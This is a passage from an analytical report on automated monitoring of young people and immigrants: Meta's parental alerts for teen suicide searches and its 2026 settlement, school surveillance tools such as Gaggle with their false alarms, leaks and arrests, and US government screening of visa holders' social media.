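A good practical argument supports this position. A helpline number is useful only if the teenager calls it, and a teenager in despair may not. A parent can sit with them that evening, lock away the medicines and ring a doctor in the morning. Parents are also better placed than a police officer at the door to recognise a false alarm, because they may know that the teenager is writing a school essay on the subject or has a friend in hospital.

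These endorsements support informing parents in principle, but they are not evidence that the alerts work, because none describes what parents did after receiving an alert or how their children were a month later. Meta selected all but SWGfL's for its own announcements, and Magid had advocated for the chat alerts before Meta introduced them.

### The Molly Rose Foundation's criticism

Molly Russell's family set up the Molly Rose Foundation after she died in 2017, aged 14, having viewed suicide and self-harm material on Instagram and other platforms. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, called the February announcement "fraught with risk" and warned that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good", the online magazine DESIblitz reported. Burrows accepts that every parent would want to know if their child was struggling, but he argues that a "flimsy" notification will leave parents panicked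 and badly prepared for the conversation that follows.

Meta attaches expert advice to each alert to help parents respond. The advice may help a parent who reads it before acting, but a parent who learns from a text message at work that their child has been searching for suicide may go straight to the child's room or phone.

Burrows also argues that Meta is passing its responsibility on to parents. Research published by the Molly Rose Foundation in September 2025 found that Instagram was still recommending material about depression, suicide and self-harm to vulnerable young people. Meta replied that the research misrepresented its efforts. In the foundation's *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended at industrial scale*, Molly's father, Ian Russell, calls it "staggering" that such content is still pervasive eight years after her death.

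Ged Flynn of Papyrus, a British charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, welcomed the attempt to involve parents but made a similar complaint. He said parents want the platforms to stop feeding harmful material to children, not to warn them after their child has searched for it.

This complaint limits how much credit the alerts deserve. If Instagram's recommendations helped lead a teenager to search for suicide, telling the parents deals with the problem late. The complaint doesn't show that the alerts do harm, though, and Meta could both send them and change what it recommends.

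### When home is the source of danger

Meta assumes that telling the parent is the cautious choice. For a teenager whose parent is violent, or who is suicidal because of what happens at home, the cautious choice would be to tell someone else. *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), accepts that supervision may work for young people who have a safe relationship with their parents but considers it plainly bad for those who don't. It also points out that Meta has no good way to tell whether the supervising adult is the teenager's parent or guardian.

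An abusive parent who receives an alert learns that the child is in distress and may be close to telling someone why. The parent could then take away the phone, which might be the child's only private way to contact a helpline.

Adjusting the threshold can't solve this problem, because even a correct alert can cause harm. In an invented example, an alert about a teenager in real danger prevents 80 units of harm in nine homes out of ten but causes 50 in the tenth. Ten such alerts prevent 720 units and cause 50, so the average result looks excellent, but the correct alert still leaves the tenth teenager worse off.

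Meta could reduce the problem by letting teenagers choose another recipient in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. It already recognises that the right person isn't always a parent, since its chatbot encourages teenagers who mention suicide to contact "a parent or another trusted adult". But the alerts go to the supervising parent, and Meta has announced no way to send them to anyone else. Choosing another recipient would give some teenagers a safer option, though a controlling parent might insist on being the one chosen.

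### Help or hiding

Teenagers may also respond to the alerts by hiding their distress better. Samaritans' *A guide for parents, carers and family members* says that young people may worry that their parents won't understand, will take their devices away or will force them to get further help. It recommends talking about harmful content regularly to make the subject less embarrassing and secretive. An alert can start such a conversation, but it also shows the teenager that a search can have the consequences they feared.

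A writer for Premier NexGen, a website for Christian parents, describes self-harm from experience as "a way to stay alive" rather than an attempt to die. The writer advises parents to calm down before they speak to their child, talking to somebody else first if they need to, and then to ask direct questions and listen. Meta's search alert refers to "suicide or self-harm" without distinguishing between them. A parent who assumes the worst may react to a child's way of coping as if it were a suicide attempt, and the child may then hide it more carefully.

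Both accounts make hiding plausible, but neither shows how common it is. The clinicians Meta consulted reviewed its chatbot's replies but not what happens after a parent gets an alert.

Meta's gradual rollout could provide better evidence. Supervised teenagers in the EU, Brazil and India began receiving notice of the search alerts on 14 May, and the alerts started the following week. If searches for suicide terms fell during those few days among supervised teenagers, but not among others in the same countries, the most likely explanation would be a chilling effect, because no parent would have received an alert yet. A chilling effect occurs when people say or seek less because they believe someone is watching. If searches fell only after parents had started receiving alerts, teenagers might be getting help or hiding their searches, and Meta would have to ask the families which. Meta has the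 search data for this comparison but hasn't reported one in its announcements.

Teenagers who switch to a friend's phone or a different chatbot won't trigger the alert, and they may also miss the helpline that Instagram would have shown them.

### The trials and the 2026 settlement

Meta announced the search alerts while defending itself in two trials. *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles case concerned whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm minors, while the New Mexico case concerned whether the company had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that he still believed existing research had not proved that social media harms mental health. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said Instagram was "clearly" introducing the alerts because of the trials.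 He added that children deserve protection whether or not their parents have enrolled in supervision.

The timing fits Golin's explanation but doesn't prove it, and a feature introduced under pressure may still help people. But the pressure could affect the threshold for alerts. If a teenager died after Meta ignored a series of searches, the family might sue and use the searches as evidence, while a family upset by a needless alert would have much less to sue over. Meta therefore has a reason to over-flag even when families would prefer fewer alerts.

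*Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta lost in both New Mexico and Los Angeles. A larger case brought by a group of US states went to trial in California on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta and 52 states and territories announced a settlement, which the California Attorney General's Office described as subject to court approval. The reported $17 billion is the maximum Meta would pay. EFF puts the payments due over ten years at more than $11 billion, with another $5 billion if Meta's competitors adopt the same measures. States therefore have a financial reason to push for similar rules on YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

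The settlement does require Instagram and Facebook to monitor searches and notify supervising parents about repeated searches for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This made the alerts that Meta had introduced voluntarily on Instagram a legal commitment on both platforms, two months before they reached Facebook. The February announcement didn't include eating disorders, which may be harder to detect from a few search terms because many healthy teenagers look up diets. The clause doesn't mention conversations with Meta AI.

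Other provisions require Meta to check teenagers' message threads for suspicious accounts, watch adult accounts for signs that the user is really a teenager, and compare device IDs, phone numbers and email addresses to find second accounts. Teenagers could use a second account to avoid alerts, so the last measure also makes alerts harder to avoid. EFF objects that the settlement will lead Meta to collect and analyse more data about young people for ten years, and that the attorneys general have not promised to keep that data out of their own investigations.

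The states set error limits for the checks that estimate a user's age. Within two years, Meta's own methods must wrongly class no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and no more than 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds, as adults. The states set no limit on how many adults those methods may wrongly class as teenagers. But the clause on search alerts does not limit either false alarms or missed searches, so Meta could comply with it even if nearly all its alerts were wrong.

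The settlement also makes a teenager's consent to supervision less voluntary. By default, teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and can use only messaging between midnight and 6 a.m. A parent can relax these limits only if the teenager enrols in supervision. The parent then also receives the search alerts, the usernames of the teenager's connections and of people who message them, and a daily notice of any adult they have messaged with for the first time. For a gay teenager who has not come out, a list of usernames could reveal as much as a search, and school monitoring software has already outed students. A 17-year-old who works evenings and wants to look at Instagram after midnight has to accept all of this monitoring.

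## School monitoring in Lawrence, Vancouver and other US districts

Many American school districts run software that scans students' emails, documents and web searches and flags signs of suicide, violence or bullying to school staff. A district can switch the software on for every student, and families often can't opt out, whereas Meta alerts parents only if the parent and the teenager have both enrolled. Staff who receive the flags can arrange counselling, but they can also suspend the student or call the police.

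The best-known product is Gaggle. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that it reaches more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts. Its competitors include GoGuardian, Securly, Lightspeed Alert and ManagedMethods. GoGuardian originally kept students away from online pornography. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reports that the company added suicide detection after a student died by suicide at a school that was testing its software, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. The first version matched keywords and produced thousands of needless alerts, so GoGuardian turned to AI.

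### What the software scans and who sees the flags

Gaggle scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and what they do on their own devices while logged in to a school account. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that an algorithm looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or school violence and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If the reviewers think the problem may be serious, the company alerts the school, phoning officials when the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police for a wellness check.

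Some vendors also scan social media. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* describes programs that search public posts on platforms such as Twitter and Instagram for phrases that might signal a threat, usually without students' explicit knowledge. These programs resemble Samaritans Radar, except that they alert a school.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) is the first detailed survey of the school monitoring industry. The researchers searched public purchasing records and an index of education products for companies that link flags to individual students. They found 14 and recorded what each company's website said between February and June 2024.

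| What the company offers | Companies (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Scanning of emails, documents and other communications | 12 |
| Scanning of searches and web browsing | 11 |
| Scanning of social media | 7 |
| Monitoring around the clock, wherever the student is | 12 |
| AI that flags activity | 10 |
| A human team that reviews flags | 6 |
| Some monitoring of computers and phones that students own | 5 |
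| A "wellness" or risk score for each student | 4 |
| Contact with the police after hours, if needed | 2 |

The four companies that don't advertise AI also flag activity automatically, but they don't explain how. Where a vendor has no reviewers, school staff receive whatever the software flags.

O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human review, but Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle employees check screenshots. The survey relied on company websites, which are partly advertising and may leave things out. If the reporters are right, at least seven of the 14 companies probably have reviewers. A district that wants to know who will read its students' writing would still have to ask the vendor.

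Students whose only computer is a school laptop are likely to be monitored more than classmates who can write privately on another one. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, argues that school devices are not the place for "open free expression", since a school may be liable if a student uses its device to make a threat. This is fair to students who have another computer and know about the monitoring. But Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) write in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* that many parents don't know the software exists and that students probably have a limited understanding of how schools use it.

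Tim Reiland, a father in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle only when he asked whether his daughter Zoe could bring her own laptop to school. The district refused. Zoe told Bryan and Lurye that she was "too scared to be curious" and then stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, even questions about her period.

### False alarms and deleted photographs in Lawrence

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, started using Gaggle in November 2023. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of the alerts, based on records the agency requested from the district. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

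Gaggle's precision in Lawrence is therefore a little over a third, about nine times the 4% reported for Samaritans Radar. But the two figures measure different things. Gaggle looks for bullying, violence and nudity as well as suicidal thoughts, so more kinds of alert can count as correct, and its reviewers discard some false flags before the school sees them. Nobody has measured Gaggle's recall in Lawrence.

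Homework caused about one alert in six. Schools ask students to write about wars, mental illness and plays in which people kill themselves, so school accounts contain a lot of alarming language from students who are fine. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites records showing that other monitoring systems flagged visits to websites with the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. A tool could avoid some of these mistakes by comparing classmates' work. If 30 students in one class write about suicide in the same week, the most likely explanation is an assignment, although one of them may also be writing about themselves.

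In Lawrence, Gaggle mistakenly flagged photography students' work as containing nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their Google Drives. Some students had backups on their own devices, which showed that it was a false alarm. A student without a backup would have lost both the work and the best evidence that there was nothing wrong with it. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

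School officials say they take such concerns seriously, but Lurye reports that they also credit the software with catching dozens of cases of imminent suicide or violence. School board member Anne Costello defended the monitoring in July 2024 as a "trade for the greater good".

If the alerts included 50 imminent threats (an invented figure, since "dozens" is vague), the district would have dealt with about 16 nonissues for each one. Most people would accept that if a nonissue meant a short conversation with a counsellor. But the board's claim is harder to assess than this ratio suggests, because the officials who chose the software also decided what counted as an imminent threat, and a friend or teacher might have noticed some of those students anyway. The benefits also have to be weighed against the scanning of every student who never triggered an alert.

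### The students' lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in federal court on 1 August 2025. They argue that the monitoring violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and the First, which protects speech and the press. According to The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, they allege that the district scanned every student's account around the clock with no reason to suspect any of them, that contractors for Gaggle reviewed the results first, and that students' work disappeared.

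Many of the students were journalists at The Budget, the school newspaper, and had a particular reason to object. They reported on the school's administrators, who also received flags about the reporters' emails and drafts. A student who wants to complain confidentially about a principal has good reason to avoid a reporter whose notes the principal might see. According to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026), administrators agreed to exempt the journalists from Gaggle, but the lawsuit alleges that they never did.

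In October 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss many of the claims, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025) reports that the district's lawyers did not mention ManagedMethods, the similar tool that replaced Gaggle, until reporters asked. The students then amended their complaint, adding that the district didn't let them opt out.

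The Lawrence school board did not vote on replacing Gaggle with ManagedMethods. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025), the board must approve only purchases over $20,000, and ManagedMethods cost $14,700 for the year. The board's president said the administration had kept members informed and had acted within its authority. The software lets the district scan students' Gmail, Google Docs and Drive for signs of self-harm, threats and lewd images. A spending limit is a poor test of which decisions deserve a public vote, because even cheap software can search students' email and documents.

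Ruling on the district's motion in April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil let the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district proceed, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. The change of vendor didn't end the case, because the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior". She removed the school board and two administrators from the lawsuit. She also dismissed graduated students' requests for an order against the monitoring, since it no longer affected them, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* reports. This makes it hard for students to challenge a monitoring system, because a federal case can easily outlast their time at school.

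The ruling did not settle whether the monitoring is constitutional. The district says it uses the software partly to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act. O'Daffer and colleagues say the law requires web filters, which block pages, and they distinguish these from software that traces worrying words to a named student. If they are right, the Act requires schools to block pornography but not to scan private emails, and the district would have to defend the scanning mainly as a reasonable way to keep students safe.

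The students have already won a dispute over public records. On 30 October 2025 they requested contracts, messages and other records about the switch to ManagedMethods, and months passed without a proper answer. The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, testified that the district had worried about student privacy, the size of the request and its effect on the lawsuit. Vratil found in June 2026 that the district had not acted in good faith. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" in an order quoted by Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, and pointed out that the Kansas Open Records Act allows agencies to redact sensitive information.

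On 27 July she set the amount at $112,425 in fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. That is nearly eight times what the district paid for a year of ManagedMethods. The trial is due to begin on 4 January 2027, and Schneider reported at the end of September that the case was still expected to go to a jury in January.

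### A deleted joke in Marana

Another lawsuit concerns a joke that a high-school student in Marana, Arizona, typed at home and never sent. He was using a school Chromebook to draft an email to a teacher about a bad grade, and he typed several jokes and deleted them. One, which he read aloud to his mother, said he would shoot up the school if he didn't get a better grade. The software had captured it, and the principal phoned his mother in less than an hour. She explained that it was a joke, but the school suspended him. According to the law firm AALRR, the suspension lasted ten days and the school also required counselling.

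The case is before a state trial court. In *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, Dunn (2026) thinks the student has a strong argument, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021) that schools have very limited power to punish what students say off campus. Dunn also thinks the school taught the wrong lesson, since the student had shown restraint by not sending the joke.

The district can reply that it warns students it scans all their email, and that no principal could ignore a message about shooting up the school. That is a good justification for the phone call, which took a few minutes and reached an adult who had been there, but a much weaker one for suspending the student after she had explained. Like a browser plugin that checks text as people type, the Marana software also captured a passing thought that the student had decided to keep to himself. If it had warned him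 instead of the school, he could still have kept the thought private.

### The Vancouver leak

Vancouver Public Schools, in Washington state, uses Gaggle on school laptops. Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the district for records showing what kind of writing set off alerts. Officials sent links to screenshots Gaggle had saved, not realising that the screenshots were not password-protected. The reporters could open almost 3,500 documents with the students' names still in them.

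Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and suicide. One had asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" A gay teenager had written in an online diary about struggling with homophobic parents. Bryan and Lurye found that the screenshots had potentially outed at least six students to school officials, after the students wrote about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. The district apologised for the release but said Gaggle was necessary to protect students.

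A collection of flagged documents is more dangerous than the same documents scattered across students' accounts. Someone who broke into one account would have to search years of homework to find a secret, and would learn about only one student. Gaggle had picked out the most sensitive writing from the whole district and saved it under the students' names. A more accurate detector would make a leak more harmful, because the collection would contain fewer harmless essays and more real disclosures.

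Gaggle has since changed the system to require a Gaggle login to open a screenshot after 72 hours. The company says the links must work without a login until then because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night. Speed matters if a student is about to attempt suicide, but for three days anyone with the link can read the newest and possibly most urgent disclosures. Gaggle could instead include the student's name and the kind of danger in the alert, so that the contact could start phoning immediately, and require a login to read what the student wrote.

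Schools could also keep less data, as Samaritans did with flagged tweets. A school may need to record that it responded to an alert, but it can do that without keeping a student's diary.

The collection was large because Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, it flagged about one in four. Creative writing may explain part of the difference. One student there, Bryn Foster, was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being safe but thought it could be "a bit much".

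Some staff see value even in the false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at another Vancouver school, said an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before. A second counsellor, who asked to remain anonymous, receives three or four alerts a month, and the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases. Families often didn't know anything was wrong. The counsellor said Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but students find ways around it once they know it is flagging them.

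Contacting a parent about self-harm can also out a student. Durham Public Schools in North Carolina piloted Gaggle in 2021, and most staff who answered surveys found it helpful. Then an advocate for LGBTQ+ people told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, a graduate, described a teacher who had promised a student that an assignment on mental health would be confidential. Gaggle alerted school officials to what the student wrote, and Thompson said the teacher hadn't known about the pilot.

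In 2023, Durham's school board voted to stop using Gaggle. The district decided the software was not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults. Trust is hard to preserve under this kind of monitoring because teachers can't guarantee that what students tell them will stay private. In one case, a teacher promised a student that a disclosure would go no further, but the software sent it on without either's agreement.

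### Flags that led to arrests and hospital examinations

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, though she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning.

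Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let them talk to her until the next day. According to her mother, she spent the night in a cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Her mother told Lurye that the comments were wrong and stupid, but that the context showed they weren't a threat.

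Patterson replied that the school system had not used Gaggle as the company intends, to find early warning signs and intervene before a problem reaches the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment," he said. His reply is partly fair, since Gaggle did not decide to arrest or strip-search anyone. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring people to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which leaves staff little discretion when a flag looks like such a threat.

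Gaggle can foresee this when it sells its software in a state with such a law. Where a false flag could lead to a night in jail, the company should require much stronger evidence before it alerts a school to a threat, or at least send enough of the conversation for staff to recognise a joke.

Schools don't always get to interpret a message before police act on it. Shahar Pasch, an education lawyer in Florida, represented a teenage girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, and the company told the FBI. Police arrested the girl at school within hours. No school monitoring tool was involved, so dropping a tool such as Gaggle would not have prevented her arrest.

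School software can prompt an equally quick response. Alexa Manganiotis, a 16-year-old at the Dreyfoos School of the Arts in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned while interviewing a teacher that two students had typed something threatening about that teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert picked it up, and "they were taken away like five minutes later", she said. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems says the software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". That speed is impressive if the threat was serious, but it left little time to find out whether the message was a joke.

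Flags about suicide can also lead to involuntary mental health evaluations. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary examinations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities order them for people who pose a risk to themselves or others.

About one alert in seven therefore ended with an examination the student had not agreed to. This share doesn't measure the alerts' accuracy, because a student who accepted help willingly would have been correctly flagged but not counted among the 72, and some of the 72 may have been in no danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. If that memory makes a student hide the next crisis, even a correct flag may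 do harm in the long run. An examination may also have kept some of these students alive, but the district has not published what happened to them afterwards.

### Whether monitoring prevents suicide or violence

No independent research has shown that school monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, a 2023 report from an American research institute, is a preliminary study of how schools use the software and what people think of it. According to Bryan and Lurye, it found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Critics often cite the lack of evidence for benefits, but researchers have not measured the harms well either.

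School staff and healthcare providers told RAND researchers about real cases in which a tool identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have found, according to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools. These accounts are good evidence that the software sometimes finds a student nobody else has noticed, but they can't show how often. The researchers relied on cases that interviewees remembered, and interviewees would be unlikely to mention a student whom an alert had frightened into silence.

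Susan Enfield, a former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, recalls a middle-school student who was possibly being trafficked. The student knew that a staff member was reading what Gaggle flagged, and used the system to ask for help. This is a strong argument for telling students about monitoring, since a student who doesn't know about it can't use it to reach an adult.

Companies have for years sold schools software that scans students' writing, but nobody has tested it properly. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), an American think tank, called self-harm monitoring an "unproven technique". O'Daffer and colleagues note that research on school cameras, guards and metal detectors suggests that these don't prevent violence. That is a weaker reason to doubt the software, because the comparison is only loosely relevant. A camera usually records an attack once it has started,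 whereas an email might reveal a plan days before.

The numbers that districts release are of little help, because they mostly count alerts.

| District | Alerts | Period | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | Over 1,200 | Ten months | Almost two-thirds judged nonissues |
| Vancouver | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | One year | Over 1,000 documents flagged for suicide over the life of the released records |
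| Owasso | Close to 1,000 | 2023–24 school year | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County | Nearly 500 | Four years | 72 involuntary examinations |

Polk County has over four times as many students as Vancouver but reported far fewer alerts, and its students are unlikely to be that much safer. The Polk figure covers alerts that reached the school safety programme, which may have been only the serious ones. Districts can also choose different settings. A high count could mean that a district finds many students in trouble, or that it flags a lot of harmless writing, such as short stories.

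A single district could not measure the effect of monitoring on suicide deaths even if it kept perfect records. At the general-population suicide rate used earlier, 0.01% a year, a district of Vancouver's size (about 22,000 students) would have roughly two deaths a year. A fall from two to one could easily be chance. Among the six million students Gaggle monitors, the same rate would mean about 600 deaths a year. Over several years, researchers might detect even a 10% reduction if they could compare these students with similar ones in districts that had not bought the software. Such a study would need cooperation from many districts or from the states that record the deaths.

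Schools could get useful evidence much sooner by following up their own alerts. RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after a suicide alert, tell families about the software and explain any way to opt out. A district that tracked outcomes could report how many flagged students saw a counsellor, how many were already getting help, and how many said the response had made things worse. These figures wouldn't prove that anyone's life had been saved, but a school board would learn far more from them than from a count of alerts.

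The benefit also depends on what help the school can offer a student it has identified. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the RAND report, said that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Owasso received 168 alerts for harassment in one school year. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying, and a federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Those families had already reported the problem to the school, so better detection would not have helped them.

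Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of employing one extra counsellor. One person could not monitor 22,000 students, and the software may find some whom no counsellor would meet. But a counsellor could spend those three years with students whom teachers, friends or parents already worry about, without having to search anyone's diary to find them.

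## Government monitoring of social media posts

Since January 2025, the US government has greatly expanded its screening of what visa holders and immigrants write online. Officials look for political opinions as well as signs of terrorism. The government can detain and deport immigrants whose posts it flags, while a flag from a school's software can lead to a suspension or a police visit.

The fullest account is the United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), in which three labour unions ask a court to stop the screening. It presents the unions' side, but much of it quotes official announcements, cables (instructions to embassies and consulates) and officials' sworn testimony from an earlier lawsuit. Other parts are based on press reports or the unions' inferences.

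### What officials collect and look for

On the day he took office, President Trump signed an order telling officials to vet foreigners "to the maximum degree possible", including those already in the country. It also required officials to ensure that they did not bear "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture or government. A second order, nine days later, concerned antisemitism and singled out foreign students and university staff.

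The State Department turned these orders into instructions for the consular officers who decide on visas. In a June 2025 cable, it told them to examine the "entire online presence" of anyone applying for a student or exchange visa, using search engines and any database the consulate can access. Applicants must set their social media accounts to public. In an earlier cable about people travelling to Harvard University, the department said that a private account, or no online presence at all, may suggest "evasiveness".

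US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on work permits, green cards and citizenship, runs its own social media checks. In February 2026 it received approval to ask applicants for every social media username they had used in the past five years. It expects about 3.5 million people to answer, including some US citizens who sponsor applications.

US law lets officials refuse entry to people who endorse terrorism, but they can interpret "endorse" very broadly. John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, testified that the term could cover calling Israel an "apartheid state", denouncing Zionism or supporting an arms embargo. He could not remember any concrete guidance on what counted as antisemitism. The complaint also relies on a New York Times report about training materials that USCIS issued in 2026. The materials include a map with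 Israel's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine" as an example of a post that should weigh heavily against a green card.

### From a report to an arrest

In early 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts to investigate campus protesters. Its leaders gave the team thousands of names. The analysts searched for each person's posts and other public material, then wrote reports, some of which went to the State Department. Officials there could revoke a person's visa, or Secretary of State Marco Rubio could find that the person's presence might seriously harm foreign policy. Either decision let immigration agents arrest the person and start deportation proceedings.

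One report concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and agents arrested him outside his home. A government spokeswoman accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda and promoting antisemitism.

Some officials had doubts about other cases. Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary, worried that the government might punish Rümeysa Öztürk without evidence of antisemitism or support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong warned that Mohsen Mahdawi could argue that the case against him concerned "actions inextricably tied to speech protected under the First Amendment". Agents arrested both, Mahdawi during his citizenship interview. By February 2026 immigration judges had ended both deportation cases because the government had not proved that it could remove Öztürk or Mahdawi.

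The human reviewers, who are supposed to catch mistakes, noticed the problem here, but review cannot protect a writer when the people in charge want to act on the opinion itself.

### How much of the work AI does

There is less evidence about the government's use of AI than about the screening itself. In March 2025, Axios cited senior State Department officials in reporting "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. A month later, NBC News reported that the Department of Homeland Security was using software to search the posts of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students. Rubio declined to explain how the government identified people, because it was "looking for more".

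Contract records show that the State Department and ICE buy tools for monitoring social media. Both have licences for SocialNet, which ICE said in 2022 could search more than 100 social networks. ICE signed a $4.2 million contract in 2023 for ONYX, whose maker advertises that it can "track shifts in sentiment and emotion" in a person's posts. A five-year contract gives ICE access to Zignal Labs, which says it analyses 8 billion posts a day.

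A contract that lets an agency use a tool does not prove that the software picked out anyone who lost a visa, and neither do the promises in a seller's brochure. Officials said under oath that the Tiger Team started with a list of names and had analysts examine the posts.

The planned scale makes more automation likely, though. USCIS completed 12,502 social media checks for "anti-American" views in the 2025 fiscal year. Checking all 3.5 million people who must hand over usernames would take about 277 times as many. If the agency checked only some of them, it would still need a way to choose, and software can do that cheaply. The State Department said in August 2025 that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". If a tool scanned them all and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 55,000 false flags.

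### The government's reasons for screening

Every government has to decide whom to admit, and consular officers know little about most visa applicants. Armstrong called social media "a goldmine of information". It would be strange to forbid an officer to read an applicant's public post praising a terrorist attack. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, described living and studying in the United States as a privilege that the government should take away from anyone who advocates violence and terrorism.

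Supporters of screening also point to attackers whom earlier checks missed. The best-known example is Tashfeen Malik, who entered the United States on a fiancée visa and, with her husband, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI's director, James Comey, said she had expressed support for jihad in private messages before she received the visa. Early news reports had described these statements as public. A search of her public posts would probably have missed those messages.

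The argument that the posts are already public is weaker here than it was for Samaritans Radar, which ignored locked accounts. The State Department tells visa applicants to unlock their accounts and treats reluctance as suspicious, so a post shared with 40 friends becomes public at the government's request.

The screening's effect on safety is also hard to judge. The totals USCIS announced are for checks performed, not threats found. An officer who refuses a visa over a post may never learn whether the applicant was dangerous.

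### The objection that opinions trigger the flags

The challengers mainly object that the government searches for viewpoints. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026) writes that the screening makes noncitizens choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. Femia works for EFF, which represents the unions.

The government's announcements support much of this complaint. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments on the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, then published examples of the comments. In its June 2025 cable, the department encouraged officers to consider refusing applicants who show "political activism", even when no security rule excludes them. Some of these posts may be cruel or offensive, but US citizens could lawfully write most of them.

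Courts have not always protected noncitizens' speech. McGraw Hill's *Unions Sue Trump Administration over Social Media 'Surveillance' Program* (2025) mentions that government lawyers have cited a 1952 case, which depended on whether the speech involved "advocating change by force and violence". That precedent helps the government much more with a post that calls for an attack than with one that calls for an arms embargo.

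A more recent ruling favours the challengers. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2026) reported that on 14 July a federal court temporarily blocked a policy of denying or revoking visas over people's work as online researchers or fact-checkers. The court found that the policy probably targeted protected work because of its viewpoint. The order is not a final judgment and concerns a separate policy, but the same objection applies to screening posts for disfavoured opinions.

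### The unions' lawsuit

The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers filed *UAW v. Department of State* in New York on 16 October 2025. They represent many university employees, including noncitizens. The case concerns people already lawfully in the United States, who have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than applicants abroad.

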